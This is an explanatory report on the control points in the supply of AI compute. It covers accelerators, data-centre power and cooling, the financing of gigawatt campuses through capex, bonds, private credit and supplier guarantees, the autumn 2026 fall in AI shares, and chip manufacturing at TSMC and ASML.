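# Who Controls the Supply of AI Compute: Money, Chips, Power and Export Licences

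## What AI compute consists of and whose consent it needs

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It consists of specialised chips, the memory beside them, the buildings that house and cool them, and the electricity that powers them. No single company or government owns all of these. A firm that wants more compute has to get chips from a manufacturer, money from investors, a connection from an electric utility and permits from local officials.

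A point of control is a step at which an identifiable person or body can grant, delay or refuse an input to compute. It is a chokepoint if one or very few parties hold it and buyers have no ready substitute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that such points give society a practical means of governing AI.

### From the chip to the data centre

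An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. "Chip" is a slightly loose word, because an accelerator can contain several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon with circuits on them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Nvidia's Rubin GPU combines two processor dies with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack this memory in layers and place it beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy.

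A large model needs many accelerators at once, so server makers mount them in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. The rack in Nvidia's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* specification holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Fast links between the GPUs let all 72 work as a single accelerator.

Equipment this dense gets very hot. A rack of the previous generation already draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as an ordinary rack in a data centre without AI, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, pass the heat to water, and release it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of such racks,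 with the cooling plant around them, a substation to bring in power from the grid, and usually diesel generators for outages.

### Operations, chips and megawatts

An operation (usually abbreviated FLOP) is one small calculation on numbers, such as a multiplication. Analysts measure a job in total operations and a machine in operations per second. A machine's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia lists its Rubin rack's peak training speed as 1,260 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is a million billion operations) with eight-bit numbers, and twice that with its four-bit format.

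A new chip does as much computation as several old ones, so counting chips is simpler but misleading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database converts each site's computing capacity into H100-equivalents. It divides the site's peak eight-bit speed by that of one Nvidia H100, an older GPU with a peak of 1.979 petaFLOP per second.

Megawatts measure the size of a site. Much of the power never reaches an accelerator, and Epoch AI estimates the losses with a chain of multipliers:

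facility power = number of GPUs × power of one GPU × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4

The 1.53 covers the rest of each server, such as CPUs and the links between chips. The 1.14 covers network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, and the 1.4 covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Multiplied together, they come to 2.44, so a site with 100 megawatts of capacity has about 41 megawatts for the GPUs. These values are based largely on Nvidia's reference designs, and real buildings differ. For the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that own very large cloud data centres, Epoch AI normally replaces the 1.4 with 1.2. A headline figure of "one gigawatt" (1,000 megawatts) is ambiguous. If it means the whole facility, about 710 to 830 megawatts remain for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a site's average power consumption is typically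 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity.

An Nvidia specification combines all three units, describing a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a peak of 700 exaFLOP per second (700,000 petaFLOP) at eight bits, or about 354,000 H100-equivalents. Sastry and colleagues put a server of eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's overhead figures for the rest of the site added, 100 megawatts would run about 49,000 H100s. By this rough estimate, the newer chip yields seven times as much compute from the same electricity. The Rubin figures are the vendor's peak values, and the real gain may well be smaller, but the amount of compute per megawatt clearly depends on the chip.

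### Training a model and running it

During training, a model learns patterns from a vast body of data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent training runs for leading models at around 10²⁶ operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that many would take about 400 million years. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is five times as large.

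At its theoretical peak, Nvidia's 100-megawatt site would match the total compute used to train Grok 4 in a little over eight days. Real runs don't sustain that peak, and newer models need more, since the compute for leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Even so, one final training run does not explain why companies want sites ten times that size. Ostrovsky reports that the final run took less than a quarter of research compute at the three developers with estimates (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models.

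Compute is also needed for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. One chatbot reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, a trillionth of a training run, but ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. AI agents, such as the programming tool Claude Code, need much more compute per task than a chatbot because they read longer inputs, do more intermediate reasoning and write longer outputs. Demand can therefore rise even when the number of users stays the same.

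Training and inference have begun to need different hardware. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat announced a separate Google chip for each, where earlier generations had a single design. What compute will be used for is now partly decided before the chip is made.

Neither job has to be near its users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds. A model, by comparison, may need ten seconds to write a long answer. Developers can therefore build where they can get electricity, which gives the utilities and local officials there a say in what gets built.

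### The chain, and who decides at each step

A chip designer decides what to build and which customers will receive it. It may share the work, as Google does with Broadcom and MediaTek on its latest TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. The designer then needs a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures other firms' designs. The foundry prints many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and decides how many wafers each customer gets and whether to build another plant. The finest patterns require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so supply also depends on ASML's production plans and on the governments that license exports of these machines.

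The memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron decide how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to produce. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one accelerator. TSMC also does most of this packaging, which it calls CoWoS, so it controls supply at two stages. Server makers assemble the accelerators into racks.

The racks need a building, which a hyperscaler, a specialist developer or a neocloud may put up. A neocloud is a newer company that rents out accelerators it has usually bought with borrowed money. Lenders and shareholders decide whether to finance the building, and local and state authorities decide whether to permit it. The utility and the regional grid operator decide when it may connect and on what terms, unless the developer builds its own power generation on site. Once the racks are running, their owner decides who uses them. A government with export controls can also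 stop a finished chip from reaching the building by forbidding its sale to a given buyer.

### Physics, shortage and refusal

The limits these parties place on supply differ in what would end them. Neither money nor permission removes a physical limit. Air can carry only so much heat out of a rack, and a chip busy with one calculation cannot do another at the same time. Engineers can often find a way around such limits, as they did with liquid cooling.

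Enough money and time will end a shortage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics preprint on supply chains, gives the example of gallium, a metal used in chipmaking. Common aluminium ores contain traces of it, yet nearly all of the world's primary supply comes from China. Akimitsu calls such concentration "built rather than geological", since other countries could build gallium plants too. Ending a shortage can still take a very long time, as with ASML's lithography machines, which took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

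A refusal ends when the person entitled to refuse changes their mind. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre at Cerrillos because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, recounts that Google withdrew the design and announced a new, air-cooled one. Google already had the money and the technology but lacked consent, so it looked for terms on which consent would be given.

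In practice the kinds run together. A foundry that cannot serve every customer has to turn some away, so a shortage hands its managers a power to refuse that they would not have in a glut. A refusal can also create a shortage, as when China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu shows why price is a poor guide to the danger here. Let *C* be the cost of a product, *p* the price of one input and *θ* that input's share of the cost. Then

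∂ln *C* / ∂ln *p* = *θ*

which means that a one per cent rise in the price of the input raises the cost of the product by *θ* per cent. If an input makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a doubling of its price adds about a thousandth to that cost. But if nobody can get the input at all, there is no chip.

Most constraints on compute are unintended, which makes them harder to recognise as the work of people than court rulings or export bans. Marciniak describes West London, where data centres helped to use up the local grid's capacity, and where from 2022 some housing developers heard that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Capacity went to whoever applied first, and data centres took a large part of it. No official had decided that data centres mattered more than homes, but the result followed from a rule that people had written and could rewrite, and from earlier decisions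 about how much grid to build.

It is useful to know whose decision would change a limit, and how soon, even if calling every scarcity a human choice leaves the phrase with little meaning. Some limits cannot be changed quickly. A foundry manager who approves a new plant today cannot have its wafers tomorrow, and many present shortages result from investment decisions that made sense years ago. Other delays can evidently be shortened. Advisers told xAI to expect its first large cluster, Colossus 1, to take two years, but it reportedly took 122 days, with gas turbines on the site.

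### Why compute is easier to govern than ideas

Sastry and colleagues contrast compute, a physical good, with data, algorithms and trained models, which are information that anyone with a copy can copy again. They name four properties that make compute governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to see its importance for governance.

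*Detectable* means that outsiders can find it. Large sites need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide, although the paper notes that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. Epoch AI has since tested this by looking for cooling units, backup generators and substations in satellite images. It estimates a site's computing power from the size and number of its fans. These estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference values, though Epoch AI had tuned its model partly on those values. Its database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 per cent. Satellite images do not show whose model is running at a site, and Epoch AI often cannot establish this.

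Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Most developers rent their chips, so a cloud company can cut off a customer remotely. Nobody has this control over a published algorithm. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody can measure researchers' talent that way. The amount is a less reliable measure of danger, and Sastry and colleagues treat training compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

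Because the supply chain is concentrated, a rule on a handful of companies can affect most of the world's advanced chips. Producers also cannot increase supply quickly, so a buyer they turn away has few alternatives.

The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and gives no other input to AI that rating. These ratings are the authors' own judgements about what is feasible. The authors disagree about which uses of this power, up to and including slowing AI progress, would be desirable. The argument also fits chips better than electricity. Akimitsu finds no dominant firm in the power supply, where physics and the pace of approvals set the limit. A utility in Ohio can refuse a data centre in its territory but has no say over one in Texas, so it holds a point of control but not a chokepoint for the whole country.

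### A one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a developer wants to open an AI campus in the United States with a total facility capacity of one gigawatt, about as much power as Seattle uses on average. The closest real example is Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Crusoe is developing for OpenAI. The plan there was to start on the site's own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. The hypothetical developer needs the following, roughly in this order.

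| What the campus must obtain | Who can grant, delay or refuse it |
|---|---|
| A customer for the compute, and the money to build | AI companies as tenants; shareholders, banks and other lenders |
| Land | Landowners; local officials who control its use |
| A promise of electricity | The utility, the grid operator and their regulators; for on-site power, turbine makers and gas suppliers |
| Building, water and air-quality permits | Local and state authorities |
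| Accelerators | The chip designer and, behind it, the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging plants |
| Electrical and cooling equipment, and a workforce | Manufacturers and building contractors |
| A live connection and working racks | The utility; the installers |
| A division of the finished compute among users | The owner of the chips and its tenants |

Several of these steps overlap, and some wait for each other. A lender will ask who the tenant is, and the tenant will ask when the power will arrive. The campus also opens one building at a time, and its plans can shrink. Crusoe cut another Texas project, Goodnight, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. At any moment, one input is the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage limits the total and more of any other input would not raise it. A hall needs both racks and power, from a grid connection or a turbine, before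 it can compute anything.

The table has no row for an export licence because chips used inside the United States do not need an American one. The developer would have to consider licences if it wanted to put the same racks abroad. Licensing rules may still affect the campus, since an American developer can try to buy the accelerators that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Chinese companies.

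## Raising the money

The developer of the one-gigawatt campus needs tens of billions of dollars, most of it before any customer has used the site. A few companies can pay most of that from their own revenue. Others have to persuade lenders, shareholders or suppliers to fund them, and any of these may refuse.

### What one gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power used by the computing equipment. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. The cost is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the measure that applies to the campus, because cooling and electrical losses leave less power for servers.

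In June 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated a much higher cost of about $47.3 billion per gigawatt of facility power for a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bernstein added up the cost of one rack's parts, about $9.1 million, and calculated that a gigawatt would power 3,557 racks.

| Cost per gigawatt of facility power | Epoch AI | Bernstein |
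|---|---|---|
| Servers (including chips) and networking | about $20.5 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Building, land, power and cooling equipment | about $9.5 billion | about $15 billion |
| Total | about $30 billion | $47.3 billion |

The first column scales Epoch AI's $26 billion and $12 billion down to its total of $30 billion.

The estimates differ partly because they are for different equipment. Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every generation of chip because it found that this cost has barely changed over time. Bernstein priced the newest rack at the memory prices it expected in 2027, when it thought high-bandwidth memory would cost about $53 a gigabyte, up from $16.60. It estimated memory and storage at $3.2 million per rack, compared with about $2 million at historical prices, a difference of more than $4 billion over a whole site. Bernstein's figure for the previous generation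 of racks was about $40.5 billion. That still leaves a gap of about $10 billion, partly because Bernstein allows more for the buildings and their equipment.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an earlier Bernstein report, puts generators and turbines at about 6 per cent of the total cost, transformers at 5 per cent, and the systems that keep servers running when the supply is interrupted at 4 per cent. At those shares, power equipment would account for roughly $7 billion of the newer total. The true share may be lower now that memory has made the racks more expensive.

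Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of a site at a round $50 billion per gigawatt in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He added that a one-gigawatt site could earn $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay would postpone about $10 billion of revenue. Huang had a commercial interest in these figures, as he was promoting a product that shortens installation.

Much of this money buys equipment that ages quickly, so investors' returns depend chiefly on how long the chips earn money. Epoch AI spreads the price of servers and buildings over their working lives and adds the return that investors expect. Each year's charge is 24 per cent of the $26 billion spent on servers and 13 per cent of the $12 billion spent on the building, or about $7.8 billion in all. Electricity, taxes and other running costs bring the annual total for a gigawatt of IT power to about $8.5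 billion. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would be about $13 billion, and if it lasted seven, about $7 billion. Electricity matters much less, since Bernstein puts it at $1.3 billion a year even at a rather high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Paying from revenue

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are the largest builders. Their managers propose and their boards approve a budget for capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The companies need no lender's consent while their businesses bring in enough cash. Shareholders can sell their shares or try to replace the directors, but at Meta they can't replace directors without Mark Zuckerberg's support because he holds a majority of the votes.

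After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the four companies' planned capex for 2026 at about $725 billion. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the companies' guidance at three dates:

| Planned capex for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 (estimate) | over 640 |
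| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

These sums include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Microsoft attributed its October cut to other firms delivering cloud capacity late and said its overall plan had not changed. The cut was not caused by reluctant investors.

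The companies have mostly indicated the direction of their 2027 spending without giving figures. Alphabet's finance chief expects a clear increase, and Microsoft's finance chief expects quarterly spending to keep rising in the first half of the year. Amazon's capex will be well above $220 billion, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). In August Nvidia predicted that its five largest American hyperscaler customers would spend $1.3 trillion, compared with market expectations of about $1 trillion, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than their available cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

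Three of the four have already reached that point. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion, while Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings or raise money from investors. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

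### Borrowing

A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade. Rating agencies grade each borrower's ability to repay, and many insurers and pension funds are allowed to buy only bonds rated "investment grade". A downgrade can remove many of the buyers and raise the interest rate the rest demand, though an agency cannot forbid a data centre. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, as LaC News24 reports, and Goldman Sachs expected another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027.

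Oracle, which rents out cloud capacity to AI companies, depends on this market more than the others do. It wants to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years. 聯合新聞網 reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years, and expects to fund growth after that from its own income. Until then, lenders have considerable influence over its plans.

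Private credit comes from investment managers such as Apollo and Blackstone, which lend directly and negotiate the terms of each loan. They often lend to a special purpose company created for a single deal, which owns the chips or the building and receives the rent. Lenders then know which assets and payments belong to them, though outsiders may find it much harder to see who owes what. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* reports that the European Central Bank has warned that AI debt is opaque, and more so because firms in the supply chain have commitments to each other and own each other's shares.

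Such lenders have financed buildings before construction began. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines five sites that will serve Anthropic. Project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf must finish the buildings, and the neocloud Fluidstack will rent them on Anthropic's behalf for an initial ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or fund a termination payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75 per cent, presumably because construction may run late and Google's guarantee is limited.

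### A loan secured on chips

A separate loan finances Anthropic's chips. Apollo's funds, Blackstone and a group of banks committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A special purpose company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

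The whole loan depends on this lease, which is the customer contract behind it. If the lease payments repaid the entire debt in equal instalments at about 6 per cent interest, Anthropic would owe around $8 billion a year once all the racks were in place. Epoch AI puts the company's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. The payment would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025 but became affordable within months. Lenders can infer little from such rapid growth about how well the revenue will hold up over five years.

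The lenders fall into three groups, called tranches, with different risks:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75 per cent | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5 per cent | No |

Broadcom works with Google on TPUs and benefits when more of them enter service. Its support lowers the interest rate, but by less than the 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B, because A2 investors are also repaid before B investors. On $24 billion, that gap is worth $660 million a year, so Broadcom's promise can save at most that much on this tranche.

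Suppose first that the market price of TPUs falls while Anthropic keeps paying. The lease still fixes the payments, and the lenders lose nothing for the moment. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Let *R* be the proceeds of that sale in billions of dollars. If none of the $34.5 billion had yet gone back to the lenders, and leaving aside interest and costs,

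Broadcom pays min(29, max(0, 30 − *R*))

B investors recover min(4.5, max(0, *R* − 30))

Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A investors would get back their full $30 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing, and the B investors would recover $2 billion. If the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would have to cover the A investors' remaining $15 billion, and the B investors would lose everything. The A investors would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion.

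The two kinds of failure would probably happen together, because if demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic could not pay its rent, few other companies would offer much for second-hand TPUs. The compute would still exist, since the racks would pass to a new user or owner who might well run them more cheaply. But lenders would ask for a higher rate or a stronger guarantor on the next loan, or would refuse to lend.

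### Supplier financing

Broadcom's promise is an example of supplier financing, in which a seller uses its own money or credit to help customers buy. Nvidia does this on a larger scale. Its *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* says that many AI clouds and model developers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support. Nvidia therefore helps "select customers" secure land, power and buildings, and says it will concentrate on exceptional sites. This means Nvidia chooses which of its financially weaker customers can borrow on terms like those available to stronger ones.

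As of the end of October 2026, Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under all its guarantees, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that is for one campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing for OpenAI. Nvidia listed another $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, which depend on those companies finding finance and getting their equipment running. It had also committed to $102 billion of cloud services and data-centre leases for its own use. Nvidia can therefore be a neocloud's supplier, guarantor and customer at once, the sort of circular link that worries the European Central Bank.

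Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is narrower than its size suggests. It covers the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, a close reading of the contracts filed with the US securities regulator, sets out the conditions for a main payment. The building must be complete, and Nvidia does not expect the first building to be finished until its financial year starting at the end of January 2028. The tenant must also default and fail to fix the default within the time allowed. Nvidia can then check the claim and may choose a remedy. By late October it had paid nothing under any guarantee, although it had separately paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy.

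A supplier can also refuse to guarantee financing, or guarantee less of it. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for a data center in Ohio but reduced this to under $120 billion. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "rigorously evaluating" future commitments now that other sources of capital were appearing.

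### Selling shares

A developer that loses money may be unable to make regular loan repayments, but it can sell shares instead. The buyers share in any profit but have no right to their money back, so they need more confidence in the company's future than a lender with collateral does.

OpenAI's plans depend heavily on such belief. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's annualised revenue that month at just over $25 billion, so the planned spending equalled about 24 years of revenue at that rate. At the end of September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At Epoch AI's price, $30 billion would pay for roughly one gigawatt of facility power. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so it can spread the cost over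 years, but the companies it rents from then need financing of their own.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised $91 billion, according to The Standard, and it has acknowledged that it may still need to borrow. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that within days the shares were trading well below the offer price of $83. The company keeps the $91 billion regardless, but a low share price would reduce what it could raise by selling more shares.

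Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state, also buy shares in AI companies and data-centre ventures. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Such investments give a foreign government a say in what gets funded, and that government may want access to AI as well as profit.

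### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI-linked shares fell sharply in October and November 2026. The decline is a partial test of whether investors can reduce how much compute companies build.

Neoclouds came under pressure over their debts in October. At the end of the month, the four largest spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. In the midterm elections in early November, Democrats made gains and many local ballots restricted data centres. The S&P 500 then fell 4.4 per cent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell 9 per cent that day and CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, fell 12 per cent. Over six weeks, the seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion, by AFP's count in The Standard.

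A lower share price matters when a company next wants to raise money, and the effect on weaker borrowers was severe. By 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters. A developer who borrowed the whole $30 billion for a campus at that rate would owe $5.4 billion a year in interest, compared with $1.7 billion at the 5.75 per cent on Anthropic's A2 tranche. The cost of insuring against default also reached record highs for Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet.

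The data-centre companies AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy paused or withdrew their planned share listings in October, according to the investment blog post *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026). SB Energy was still amending its registration papers on 19 November, so it had apparently not abandoned its listing.

There is little good evidence that anyone cancelled compute. Freedom Bunker's *Musk Says “SoftBank Is Defaulting On Turbine Orders”* (2026), a repost of market commentary and a weak source, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was discussing changes to its capacity plans for 2027. The post also claims that Microsoft was winding down an agreement to rent cloud capacity from Oracle, and that the bank ING was trying to sell about $500 million of data-centre loans. If true, these are signs of caution, but they don't show that anyone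 cancelled a data centre. Elon Musk's claim that SoftBank was defaulting on orders for gas turbines came with no evidence.

The largest programmes continued. Alphabet and Amazon kept their 2026 budgets and pointed to higher ones for 2027, and Anthropic completed its listing. On 17 November Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of about $130 billion, up from $115.8 billion. Kress said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. She has an interest in saying so, but customers with compute to spare do not usually accept such increases.

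The test is limited because the hyperscalers published their budgets before the worst of the fall and cannot easily withdraw orders they have placed. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to 聯合新聞網. Any cuts would appear later, first in new guidance and then, a year or more afterwards, in fewer data centres. Investors were also reacting to voters, not only to debt, and a share price that falls because a county may refuse a permit is weak evidence about the power of shareholders. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 per cent of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk, Reuters reports.

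### How much financiers decide

One view is that a handful of financiers determine how much compute exists, and the same few names do recur. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe Anthropic's chip loan as the first deal on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, and Nvidia's decision about one guarantee changed the support for a single campus by more than $100 billion. At a panel that The Information held with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, the theme was that capital had overtaken compute as the main bottleneck. That is true of these three companies, which are neoclouds that depend on outside money, but it may not be true of others.

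Epoch AI, by contrast, argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and much of the money was in place before revenue jumped. This is good evidence of what lenders will do when markets are confident and a richer company backs the borrower, but weaker evidence of what they will do in a market where CoreWeave's bonds yield 18 per cent.

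The argument that rich companies need nobody's consent has weakened over the past year, because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon no longer have cash left over. Their shortfall of $45.2 billion in the third quarter equals about 22 per cent of the $207 billion that the four largest builders spent. Without outside investors or their own savings, the four could still have paid for almost four-fifths of that spending. Investors have a growing influence on how fast these companies expand, but they are far from able to stop the expansion.

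Investors' refusal to provide money can stop a neocloud or AI laboratory from getting compute, but it may not reduce the total supply. While accelerators are scarce, Amazon or Microsoft can buy the racks that a neocloud cannot finance, so the refusal mainly affects who owns the compute. Investors would lower the total only if they turned away so many buyers that chips were left unsold, or if chipmakers expected this and built fewer factories.

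## Getting the chips made

Once the developer of the one-gigawatt campus has its money, it needs accelerators from a designer such as Nvidia or Google. Long before, the designer had to guess how many chips its customers would want and reserve capacity at a foundry, which for nearly every leading accelerator is TSMC. How soon the campus gets its racks depends on that guess and on how much of the designer's request the foundry accepted.

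### From a finished design to a working accelerator

The designer sends its finished layout to the foundry, which uses it to make masks. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. By then the two companies have usually worked together for years, because engineers draw a layout for one foundry's process and can't move it to another without redoing much of the work. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said it takes about five years to test a technology, prepare the capacity and reach volume production.

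The designer then orders wafers. For each layer, machines use lithography, which means coating the wafer with a light-sensitive material and projecting the mask's pattern onto it. They then etch or deposit material along the pattern's lines. A wafer goes through hundreds of such steps. Foundries name each generation of their process in nanometres, although the names no longer match the size of any part of the chip. Newer accelerators mostly use the 3-nanometre generation, and 2-nanometre production is growing quickly.

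The chips are then packaged using CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines place processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a wafer of interposers, which are thin layers of very fine wiring. They then cut the wafer into units and mount each unit on a substrate, a small circuit board. This packaging wafer is separate from the wafer on which the processors were made, and it carries only about ten accelerators.

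Machines test the dies before packaging and the whole accelerator afterwards, when a fault can waste good memory as well as good processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper chips, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests mean each machine handles fewer chips a day, and Wei said in July that testing machines were in short supply.

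| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating an advanced wafer | roughly three to five months | industry rule of thumb |
| Packaging and testing | roughly one to two months | industry rule of thumb |
| Obtaining new equipment | about seven to nine months | press reports |
| Opening TSMC's newest plant in Tainan | 15 to 20 months from announcement | TSMC's plan |
| Developing a new process and producing in volume | five to seven years | TSMC |

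A chip designer that has reserved manufacturing capacity can have working accelerators about half a year after the wafers enter the factory, but a designer without a reservation may have to wait until someone builds a new plant.

### The machines that only ASML makes

ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, as IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. Older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML had to enclose the beam in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second.

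The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell lithography machines, but not EUV ones. A chipmaker can print fine patterns on older machines by splitting each pattern into several exposures, as Chinese foundries without access to EUV do. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so multiple exposures are a poor substitute for EUV at high volume.

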